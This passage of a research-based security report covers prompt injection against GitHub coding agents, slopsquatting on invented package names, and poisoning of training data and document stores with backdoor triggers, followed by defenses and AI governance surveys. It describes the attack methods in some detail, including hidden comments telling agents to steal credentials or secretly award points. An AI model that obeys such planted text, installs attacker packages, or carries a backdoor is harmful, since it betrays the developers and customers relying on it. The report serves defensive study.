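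The ticket team's review agent has its default token and no limits. If the team's repository is public and the agent reviews outside contributions, the agent would be in the exposed minority, and the live tests would be a better guide for the team than the scans.

### Attacks already posted on GitHub

Attackers have started to try this, though not often. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to an agent. Such text is usually in an HTML comment, which the web page doesn't display. After reviewing every remaining candidate by hand, they found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. The manual review mattered because only 32 of the 1,019 items that a language model had labeled as attacks were real.

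More than half of the 43 attempts targeted an agent that the project runs, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so whoever wrote those must have read the workflow file first. The most common goal was to steal credentials. In the Codex repository, whose labeling workflow was the example above, someone hid text that posed as an update to the labeling agent's instructions and told the agent to contact an outside server. Some attempts were less ambitious. One account posted the same bait in eleven of its own repositories, asking any agent that worked on the issue to star all of the account's projects.

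Another case shows how little technical skill an attack can take. The owner of a small Discord game lets players request features, which a bot files as issues and a coding agent then builds. One player's request for a new command contained hidden text that also asked for the player to be given a million points and for that part to be kept secret during review.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models to see whether they would have worked. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but no model carried out any after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Removing the comments is easy to automate, and a team loses little by it, since people reading the page never see them. It would not have protected Cline, where the attack was in the visible title of an issue. The census did not cover visible titles or configuration files in pull requests, so the number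 of attempts by those routes is unknown.

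## Experiments on package names invented by AI coding tools

A coding tool can bring an outsider's code into a project even when nobody has tried to manipulate the tool. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, which researchers call package hallucination. If somebody registers one of these invented names on a public registry, the next developer who follows the same advice installs that person's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term for this attack, slopsquatting, to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

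### How the attack works

An attacker asks one or more models many programming questions and notes which of the recommended packages are missing from the registry. The attacker then publishes a malicious package under each of those names. PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address publish a package, and neither reviews a first upload. Later, a developer asks a similar question and gets the same name, since models tend to repeat the names they invent. The package manager installs the malicious package, and its code may run before the developer has used it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, estimates the model fees for a large search like this at about $1,160.

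Two older attacks also exploit package names. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two letters away from a popular package and waits for people to mistype it. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a public package under the same name as a company's private one, and the package manager may fetch the public package instead. The security researcher Alex Birsan breached Apple, Microsoft and other companies this way in 2021. Slopsquatting needs neither a typing mistake nor a leaked internal name, because the model invents the package name and may give the same one to thousands of developers.

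### How often models invent names

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and 576,000 code samples. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open models 21.7%. The researchers collected 205,474 different invented names, and 81% of these names each came from only one model.

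Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. He reused the original prompts, about 40,000 programming questions split evenly between Python and JavaScript, and collected 199,840 answers. The models invented between 3.6% (Haiku) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, invented 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed for at least one leading open model.

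Small open models still invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by asking them to recommend packages in four programming languages. Depending on the model, between 16% and 48% of the recommended packages did not exist.

Churilov's ranking of the models depends on whether he counts invented names per mention or per answer. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. GPT-5.4-mini ranked worst per mention but best per answer, largely because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. The models may invent names more often on new questions, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained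 on them.

Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are the most valuable names for an attacker, since registering one could reach customers of four AI companies. They make up less than 5% of the different invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half differ from a real package's name by a single character, so in practice slopsquatting and typosquatting overlap.

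Outsiders can't register some of the 104 names. Four are in an npm scope that belongs to the Ember project, and PyPI blocks some names under its own rules. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier version of the list and said 41 of the Python names on it were still open for registration.

### Why the numbers went down

These figures come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, from November 2026. The first three versions gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1% and a list of 127 shared names. Those versions used package lists from 2025 to check each name, so a package published after the lists were made counted as invented even if it existed when the model mentioned it.

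The earlier versions also counted some correct code as errors. A Python program imports the OpenCV image library as "cv2", but the developer installs it as "opencv-python", so treating import names as package names makes some real packages look invented. Of the 296 mentions that the new version removed for Claude Haiku, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept.

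For the new version, Churilov queried the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, using two methods for each registry. He counted a name as absent only if all the checks agreed, and he compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. He also found that his stored data gave 139 shared names under the old method, not the 127 he had published.

The modest improvement from the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024 to the corrected rates may not be real, because Churilov took his extraction method and original package lists from the 2024 study. If that study contains similar errors, the fairer comparison is with his uncorrected range of 4.6% to 6.1%, which shows no improvement.

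Another counting error is to treat modules such as "math" as invented because they aren't on PyPI, although they come with Python. Djire and colleagues found that this error raised the measured rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 32.3% under default settings, and by as much as 9.4 percentage points under one of the defenses they tested. Churilov checked for this error and found none in his data.

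Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a tool that rejects code containing suspicious packages. With the same small model, the share of prompts on which the model used up its attempts fell from 79% to about 30%, mostly because they fixed how the tool read package names and added a table of import names. The prompt sets only partly overlapped, but the drop was far larger than the differences among Churilov's five models. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore an unreliable way to judge which model is safer.

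### Who registers the names

On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent his list of shared names privately to PyPI and the security company Socket. The next day he committed it to a public repository by mistake, and it stayed there until November 7. He used the mistake to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

In those six months, people registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%). This is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe. The archived copy had only 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it. With so few published names, the test could reliably detect only an increase from 1% to more than 10%.

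A registered name also isn't necessarily an attack, since researchers and defenders reserve names too. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. One was an empty placeholder whose publisher described it as a name reservation, and another contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the experiment, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had already removed the malware when the models recommended these names. The 3.6% to 5.0% excludes them because Churilov did not count a name as invented if a package had already used it or if he could not date the package. npm has replaced its 13 packages with placeholders, which prevent anyone else from taking the names.

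### A team with 1,000 package mentions a week

Suppose the ticket team's coding tools mention 1,000 packages a week. At Churilov's rates, 36 to 50 of those mentions would be invented names. Somebody registered about 1.1% of the invented names (25 of 2,282) within six months. If the same share applies to mentions, 0.4 to 0.55 mentions a week, or roughly one every two weeks, would point to a package that somebody has since registered.

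The estimate's weak point is that 1.1% is a share of names, and models repeat some names much more than others. One of the 25 registered names was on the shared list. If each name came up as often as the average name in its group, on or off the list, the 25 would account for about 1.0% of invented mentions, so the estimate would barely change. But an attacker has good reason to pick common names. Registering ten average names from the shared list would capture another 4% of invented mentions, or about two a week for this team.

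The estimate also assumes that the team's questions resemble Churilov's, that outsiders have had about six months to register the names, and that the tools answer from memory without checking a registry. Most of the registered packages may be harmless. If only the one package known to have carried malware was malicious, the team would see its name about once a year, and the package would do damage only if someone installed it before npm removed it. A company with a hundred such teams would see the name about twice a week.

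### Agents that search and install

An agent that can run commands can check a package registry instead of relying on memory. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave 60 small tasks to Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each task was designed around a popular package that it did not name. For Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust, both agents usually added packages with the package manager's own command, which consults the registry. For Java, Opus checked the registry first in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. For GitHub actions, which have no such command, both agents wrote outdated versions from memory in all 30 runs.

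Whether the agents checked thus depended heavily on the tools each language provides. However, the experiment measured outdated versions, not invented names. It also used some of the most downloaded packages, whose names a model is least likely to get wrong.

If an agent tries to install an invented name that nobody has registered, the command fails and the agent can look for the right package. Once an attacker has registered the name, the same command succeeds and installs the attacker's package. An agent that installs packages itself is therefore protected from most invented names, but not from those an attacker has registered.

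*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested for invented names only in a small control. Agents set up a project that imported Celery, a well-known Python library, but the project's documentation named no package. All seven models worked out the right name in every run.

The main tests covered 40 wrong package names that an attacker had put in a project's files. Each name was tested three times on each of nine combinations of agent program and model, for 1,080 runs in total. The agents installed the wrong package in 91 runs, 46 of them with the Cursor agent. They caught nearly all obvious misspellings but sometimes accepted a real package's name with the hyphen or dot changed. In 68 of the 91 runs, the agent noticed the problem after installing the package, which is too late if the package runs code during installation.

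Agents were much worse at noticing an untrustworthy source. In one test, the project's instructions told the agent to use an additional package registry that the attacker controlled. When the registry had a local address, eight of the nine combinations installed the malicious package in at least seven of ten runs. Claude Opus 4.8 caught it in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Checking for invented names would not help here because the package name can be correct.

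### Instruction files that steer the choice

An attacker can also choose a package name first and then get a model to recommend it. Besides a project's own configuration file, many coding agents load reusable instruction files, often called skills or rules, that developers download from marketplaces and other people's repositories. These files can specify which libraries to prefer. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered such a file to promote a package of their choice, then gave five open models ordinary Python tasks.

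The simplest version of the added text told the model to prefer the package. With it, Llama 3.1 8B named the package in 7% of its answers and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B in 88%. The researchers then had another language model repeatedly rewrite the text, building on whatever worked, which raised the rates to 79% and 100%. On popular Stack Overflow questions, the rewritten files produced lower rates of 39% and 62%. The researchers had switched off the part of their method that penalizes suspicious text, so these results apply to an attacker who doesn't mind being conspicuous.

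Removing the package's name from the file or heavily disguising it reduced the success rate to zero. A working file therefore has to contain the name in some recoverable form, which a careful reader could find.

Automated scanners often missed the files. Of three tools that compare a file with known patterns, two found nothing and one rated the files as low risk. Only one of four tools that use AI to judge a file caught them. A commercial sandbox, which runs the file and records what happens, caught all of them. The researchers then rewrote one file to avoid the problems the scanners had reported. The AI tool that had caught the files no longer flagged it, and the sandbox rated it suspicious instead of malicious. The altered file still got the package into 66% of answers, down from 90%.

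Liu, Hsu and colleagues did not test commercial agents or actual installations. For a rough idea of how stronger systems might respond, Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Qu and colleagues. In that study, open requests to do harm always failed against strong defenses, but the same attack succeeded 12% to 34% of the time when hidden in documentation that the agent reused. Attacks in pull requests were similarly more successful in configuration files than in descriptions.

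### Defenses inside the model

Researchers have tried several ways to stop models from inventing package names. Djire and colleagues put search results from the registry into the prompt to give the model real names to choose from. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use constrained decoding, which restricts what the model can write. When the model starts an install command, their software blocks every continuation that can't end in a name on a list of real packages.

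The other two methods change the model's weights. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find the parts of a model that most affect its preference for invented package names and train a small correction for those parts. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own answers, reinforcing real names and suppressing invented ones.

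| Defense | Models tested | Invented names before | After | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry search results in the prompt (Djire and colleagues) | Eight open models, 1–8 billion weights | 29.7% | 18.1% | JavaScript rate rose 12.7 points on average |
| Constrained decoding (Liu, Liu and colleagues) | Five models; figures for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 11.6% | 0% | 0.05–0.3 seconds more per answer |
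| Model editing (Liu, Zhao and colleagues) | Three open models, 7–8 billion weights | 44.2% | 15.3% | Almost none on how often answers included a real package |
| Training on its own answers (Spracklen and colleagues) | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion weights | 21.2% | 2.6% | Coding score rose 1.6 points |
| Training on its own answers (Spracklen and colleagues) | DeepSeek-Coder, 16 billion weights | 27.8% | 6.1% | Coding score fell 4.2 points |

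The starting rates aren't comparable, because the studies that changed the weights deliberately chose prompts that often produced invented names.

Registry search helped with Python, Ruby and Rust but made seven of the eight models worse at JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm index or search settings, so a team should test registry search separately for each language it uses. Prompts that already contained made-up package names raised the rate by up to 45 points. Registry search and having the model review its own answer worked best against these prompts.

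The zero for constrained decoding follows from its design, since the software can't write a name in an install command unless that name is on its list. Invented names can still appear in import statements and dependency files. The constraint may also push the model toward a real package that is wrong for the task. A list made before an attacker registers a package won't include it, but a list that copies the registry every day soon will. Customers of a hosted model can't add this defense themselves, because it requires control over how the model picks each word.

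Model editing worked best on the task used for the edits. The edited models invented 65% fewer names on new prompts asking for package recommendations, but only 13% fewer when writing code, which is what most developers use them for. Some competing methods appeared to do even better because the models had stopped naming packages. With Llama 3.1, two of these methods eliminated invented names from install commands, but the answers contained no real packages either.

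Spracklen and colleagues tested their method on 40 rewordings of the 20 training prompts. The improvement survived rephrasing, but the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar topics. The method also counts any name in the registry as real, so an attacker who registers an invented name before the training could teach the model to recommend it. Churilov's registration figures suggest that this opportunity is rare but does exist.

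### Checks before installation

A team that uses a commercial model can check each package name after the model writes it and before anything installs it. The simplest check is to look up whether the package exists in the registry. Raj and Sahu's tool does this first, then uses a classifier to judge existing packages, mainly by their number of maintainers and whether they link to GitHub. Across 385 runs with two open models, it flagged 179 package mentions. Half of them were names already on PyPI, which an existence check alone would have let through.

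That half is not a count of attacks, because Raj and Sahu did not establish that the packages were malicious, and some of the flagged names are import names of well-known libraries. An attacker could also add a GitHub link to make a package look more legitimate.

Bagmar and Saraf built a stricter check that examines a package's name, age, source and known flaws before an install command runs. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried and wrongly flagged 5 of PyPI's 1,000 most downloaded packages. But they designed it for those attacks, and it doesn't cover install commands that take package names from a project file. In the attack it missed, the recommended package was real but unrelated, and every agent had refused to install it.

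Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, blocks an agent from adding a package that doesn't exist or a version that isn't the newest. In their experiment, the agents corrected more than 90% of the outdated versions after YUL rejected them. But YUL allows install commands that give no version, so an invented name that someone has registered could still get past it. Requiring the newest version is also risky on the day of an attack. On the morning of March 24, YUL would have steered an agent toward the malicious LiteLLM release, unless the company using it also waited a few days before accepting new releases.

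## Experiments on poisoned training and retrieval data

Checking package names does not screen the customer tickets that the hypothetical team's classifier is trained on every night. Poisoning means planting data in a training set or document store so that a model later misbehaves. Experiments have needed surprisingly little planted data, although the smallest amounts were for simple behaviors. Few attacks on real products have been documented.

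### Where outsiders can write

Teams that adapt models to their own data tend to run similar pipelines. An ingestion job copies raw data from its sources, a cleaning job removes duplicates, empty records and spam, and a training job fine-tunes a base model on what is left. Many teams also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which an indexing job loads documents into a store and a program attaches the closest passages to each question, as the team's routing library does with past tickets.

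At the ticket company, customers can write to nearly all of this data. The cleaning job keeps any ticket that looks like a genuine complaint. Support staff label each ticket by the department they close it in, so a customer controls the text of a training example but not its label. The tickets also go into the index of past tickets, where a new one can influence answers without any training. Strangers probably wrote some of the base model's training data too, since most language models learn from text on the public web.

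Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a stranger's web comment reaches training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Without posting anything on real sites, they replaced the comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the cleaning steps of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality, which were not designed to stop attackers. Overall, about 0.13% of pages could carry a planted comment into the training data, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

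### 250 poisoned documents

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest poisoning experiment up to that time, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran every combination three times.

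The documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each one began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the phrase. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

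With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, and this 22-fold difference hardly affected the result.

Gibberish is easy to measure and does little harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviors that are harder to plant, such as writing flawed code or ignoring safety rules.

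Graf and colleagues combine the 250 documents with their own figure of 0.13% and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. The estimate is rough because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about thirty times the length of their comments, which averaged 37.5 words. They also trained small models on comments that favored one company over a rival. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, the planted comments raised the preference for the favored company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After ordinary instruction training, the poisoned model differed from a clean one by less than three percentage points.

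### A classifier and a coding model

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, by You and Lowd (2025), describes the experiment closest to the ticket team's situation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on film reviews, news articles and blog posts. The attacker could add training examples but not change the model or the training process. The added examples had correct labels, and the trigger was a slight quirk of style, such as casual internet slang, that a language model had added to ordinary texts.

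With 5% of the film reviews poisoned in this way, the classifier labeled 97% of negative reviews written in slang as positive. Its accuracy on normal reviews did not drop. Seven students then tried to pick out the poisoned reviews from a mixture and missed 64% of the slang ones.

An attacker could do the same to the ticket team by sending hundreds of real billing questions that share a quirk. Staff would correctly file them under billing. Later, a security flaw report with that quirk would go to billing and wait there. The attacker in You and Lowd's experiments used the clean training data to choose the most effective examples, which a customer couldn't do because customers can't see other people's tickets.

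Some developers also train on users' ratings of a model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by someone with an ordinary account who can only write prompts and vote. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. The researchers trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on simulated votes of this kind. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model picked a false financial headline in 73% of two-choice questions, up from 34%.

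The attack was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model mostly returned to its original answers about invented facts, even when 40% of the training data was poisoned. But with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, it turned off a security check on web connections in 60% of its coding answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train a model to favor something it can already write than to teach it a new claim.

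### Why the number matters more than the percentage

If the ticket team's training set grew from 10,000 tickets to a million, the effect on an attacker would depend on how much poisoned data a backdoor requires. If it required 2.5% of the data, the attacker would have to plant 25,000 tickets instead of 250, and somebody would probably notice. If it required 250 tickets at any size, the attacker would have no extra work, and the growth would help to hide the attack. A reviewer who read 1,000 random tickets would see about 25 poisoned ones in the smaller set, but would have only about a 22% chance of seeing any in the larger set.

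The likely reason is that clean tickets almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them teaches the model little about what the trigger should mean. Each training example changes the weights slightly, and the poisoned examples all change them in the same direction.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They summarized these runs with a formula in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples:

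success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which pushes the success rate toward 100%. Dataset size matters far less. By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. The formula predicts the trend better than the threshold, since it gives 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, and the actual runs needed more.

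The rule has exceptions. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They deleted every answer that hinted at the target, but other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favor the target. The percentage of poisoned examples mattered in this attack, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also works with percentages, but it studies a different kind of harm, the loss of general quality that random corruption causes in a model.

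A fixed number of poisoned examples therefore seems to be enough when the clean data contains little about the trigger or topic, but seems less likely to be enough when the poison has to change the model's general behavior. You and Lowd tested fixed percentages, so it is unknown how their attack on classifiers would scale.

### Poisoned document stores

*ToxicRAG* (2026) explains that an attacker poisoning a document store must get a passage into the search results and then get the model to rely on it. The best-known experiment is PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), planting five passages per question made the system give the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. In one version, the attacker could add text to the store but had no inside knowledge of the search software. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which follows the same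 set-up, used stores of 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages.

Five planted passages can affect a model's answers even in a store of millions, because the model receives only the few passages that most closely match the question. A planted passage therefore competes only with others on the same subject. However, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction in which the attack succeeded less often as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. Perhaps the added documents included better answers to the targeted questions, which a larger store doesn't necessarily have.

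Small knowledge bases on a narrow subject look especially vulnerable to poisoning. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), one planted rule in a store of about 60 appeared in the search results for roughly 85% of prompts. That figure covers only retrieval, the first step of the attack. *RAG Safety* (2025) found that poisoned facts reached the model more often than they appeared in its answers, but a false fact tended to dominate the answer once the model accepted it.

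Planted text can also affect tasks the attacker did not target. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) tested this on a system that looks up code examples before writing a program. The store it searched held 85 poisoned items and 12,053 clean ones. Of 50 untargeted programming tasks, the system retrieved a poisoned item for eight, and the attack succeeded on six of those.

### Little evidence from real systems

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an outsider putting a backdoor into a named production model by planting training data. Outpost24's *What is AI Data Poisoning?* cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users provoked into posting offensive messages within a day of its launch in March 2016, though Outpost24 acknowledges that this was different from planting examples in a training set.

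OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in an incident database, reports that poisoning has already caused harms such as misleading recommendations to consumers. But an AI wrote the entry's explanation from a press article, and the explanation refers to language models in general. Researchers have also estimated that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images, would cost about $60, but this isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

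Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a particular dataset, however few documents the attack needs. This may partly explain the lack of cases, but an attacker wouldn't face that difficulty with the ticket team, which collects text from anyone with an account. Cases may also be missing because poisoning is hard to detect, since a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger and a misrouted ticket looks like any other mistake.

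### What the defenses achieved

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) distinguishes teams that hold the training data, which can look for bad examples and retrain, from teams that have only a downloaded model. The ticket team holds the tickets it trained on but not the training data for its base model. The table gives the success rates of several attacks with and without a defense.

| Defense | Attack | Success without it | Success with it |
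|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on training data, called CUBE (You and Lowd) | Five style triggers in film reviews | 72–100% | 20–44% |
| AI judge that knows how the attack works (Draganov and colleagues) | Hidden preference in GPT-4.1 mini, four targets | 36–78% | 32–68% |
| Paraphrasing every answer (Draganov and colleagues) | The same | 36–78% | 22–52% |
| At least 100 examples of correct behavior (Souly and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 switching to German | Over 80% | Below 30% |

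In Draganov and colleagues' tests, a word-frequency check and an AI judge both caught every example of a crude attack that relied on an odd made-up word, but no filter in the main comparison caught more than 6% of the examples poisoned with hidden preferences. The researchers call the benefit of paraphrasing marginal, but for GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the preference for Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%, while the preference for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Poisoned examples made up all of the training data in the main comparison, and half of it when the preference depended on a trigger. An attacker who submits tickets would find shares that large hard to reach, so the method is a bigger threat to teams that buy synthetic training data.

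Restricting sources can be very effective for document stores. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that isolates private documents from public ones and filters what it retrieves. No poisoning attack succeeded in its tests on four datasets. The ticket team can't copy this directly, because its private documents are messages from the public. The team could limit how many tickets from one account enter the training set or the index. An attacker who needs 250 tickets would then have to create many accounts, although none of these experiments tested such a limit. Graf and colleagues similarly propose giving less weight to web pages that accept anonymous posts, but they haven't tested this either.

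Testing a model before release catches some attacks better than others. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models with a hidden preference, an AI judge noticed something odd every time, but it also flagged 30% of the tests on a clean model. Direct questioning did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests would also have missed the problem in You and Lowd's classifiers.

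Retraining may remove a backdoor that nobody has found. Souly and colleagues' examples of correct behavior worked quickly, but they taught the model to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the planted behavior. A defender who doesn't know the trigger or its effect can't write such examples. Training on unrelated clean data also weakened some of the study's backdoors, but more slowly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes other work in which backdoors remained highly active after further fine-tuning on different datasets.

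The ticket team retrains every night on recent tickets. Poisoned tickets will eventually drop out of the training set, so an attacker may have to keep sending more. But each night's training set overwrites the last, so if the team discovered a backdoor on Friday, it could not check which tickets Monday's model was trained on.

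## Surveys and rules on how organizations govern AI

If the ticket team kept each night's training set, it could at least investigate a backdoor after finding one. Storage is cheap, but somebody has to decide to keep the copies and check that the nightly job saves them. Governing AI inside a company largely means making such decisions and giving someone the authority to enforce them. Recent surveys put the share of companies with some formal approach to AI anywhere from 24% to 97%, depending on who asked and how they worded the question.

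### What Red Hat's 59% includes

Red Hat's *The state of cloud-native security* (2026) is the survey closest to the ticket team's situation. Red Hat, which sells a Kubernetes platform and security tools for it, surveyed 600 IT professionals online between August 25 and September 23, 2025. It recruited them through expert networks and online panels, and all worked at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 79% agreed that generative AI was creating new security challenges in their cloud environments, and 59% said their organization had no documented AI policy.

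Red Hat later writes that "nearly 60% of companies surveyed have no AI governance today", which overstates its own data. In the survey, 41% of companies reported documented policies, and the other three answers got 38%, 14% and 7%. Judging by the order of the answers, 38% were exploring or drafting guidelines, 14% had informal or team-specific rules, and 7% had nothing. The share with no rules in force would then be between 7% and 45%, because companies drafting guidelines may or may not already follow informal ones.

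Red Hat reports that 61% of companies lack a defined cloud-native security strategy, but most of those companies (38% of all respondents) have a strategy that is "still evolving".

Even the 41% is hard to interpret, because a documented policy may tell staff only not to paste customer data into chatbots. The ticket team's company could have that policy and still run a classifier that nobody owns.

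Red Hat also found that 49% of organizations sign container images and verify the signatures, compared with 74% that use identity and access management. DigiCert's *The State of Software Supply Chain Security 2026* (2026) found that only 12% of respondents say they "always" sign container images. Both figures could be right, because a company where a single team signs its images would count toward the 49% but not the 12%. DigiCert sells signing products and so benefits from a low figure, but the word "always" probably explains most of the gap.

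### Other surveys, other questions

Several other vendors have asked about AI governance. *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026* (Underhill, 2026) summarizes a JFrog report, and *Black Duck Report Reveals Software Supply Chains Vulnerable* (CIO Influence) describes one from Black Duck. Irish Tech News published the announcement of Cloudsmith's 2026 survey. *Beyond the Black Box* presents Manifest Cyber's findings on shadow AI.

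| Survey | Who answered | What the company asked about | Result | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | 600 IT professionals | Documented AI policies | 41% have them | Kubernetes platform and security tools |
| JFrog, in Underhill | Number not given | "Certified" AI model governance programs | 97% claim to have one | Artifact storage and scanning |
| Black Duck, in CIO Influence | 540 people | Comprehensive strategies to secure AI-generated code | 24% have adopted them | Application security testing |
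| Cloudsmith, in Irish Tech News | Number not given | Monthly hours spent checking AI-generated code | 31% spend 10 hours or less | Artifact storage |
| Manifest, in *Beyond the Black Box* | Executives and security practitioners | Unauthorized use of AI models and datasets | 63% of organizations report it | Tracking of software and AI components |

The 97% figure is out of line with the other results. In the same JFrog survey, 18% of respondents admitted having no active policies for developers' AI tools or not enforcing them consistently. If the same people answered both questions, at least 15% gave both answers. The two answers may refer to different things, since a company can review every model in its products and ignore the coding assistants on its laptops. But JFrog also found that 53% of organizations download models directly from public registries, so some of the certified programs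 may not involve much checking.

Cloudsmith's figure for hours spent checking code is hard to interpret without the size of the company, since ten hours a month might be thorough for a team of five but negligible for a thousand developers. The survey also found that 93% of respondents' organizations use AI-generated code and that 5% do not explicitly audit it. Cloudsmith's previous survey had 307 respondents, according to its *Security is a leading priority for 2025* (2025).

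Cloudsmith also reports 17% for two different findings. In the announcement, 17% of respondents are very confident that AI is not introducing new vulnerabilities into their code. In *The 2026 software supply chain security gap* (2026), which advertises a webinar about the survey, 17% have automated scanning for risks such as invented package names. Both figures may be correct, or someone may have confused the two findings.

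Manifest's 63% is the main figure here for the prevalence of shadow AI. An organization is counted the same way whether it found one unapproved dataset or hundreds, so the figure doesn't show how much shadow AI there is. It could also be too low, because respondents can only report what they have discovered.

Practitioners who met in September 2025 described a less formal process than the word "certified" implies. According to Rahman and colleagues, companies find it hard to decide which outside models to trust, and often rely on company agreements and internal checks. Legal approval and the location of the data also influence the choice. Developers choose most ordinary packages themselves, and security teams get involved when a scanner reports a problem. The group was too small to represent the industry, but participants couldn't be quoted by name, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

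### What cloud accounts show

A company that scans its customers' cloud accounts can see which software is installed without relying on what employees know or admit, but it usually can't see whether anyone approved the software.

Tenable (2026) reported in February that 70% of organizations had integrated at least one third-party package for AI or for the Model Context Protocol, "often without central security oversight". The percentage comes from scans made between April and December 2025. The remark about oversight can't come from those scans, because a package list doesn't record who reviewed the packages. Tenable sells the scanning software and did not say in its announcement how many organizations the scans covered.

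The best-known figure in Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* is described differently in the announcement and the report. The announcement says that 18% of organizations have granted AI services administrative permissions. In the report, the 18% are organizations with an overly powerful role (a set of cloud permissions) that one of Amazon's AI services can use. Only 13% have a role in the most serious category. The permissions may never have been used, so they show only how much damage an attacker could do after getting in.

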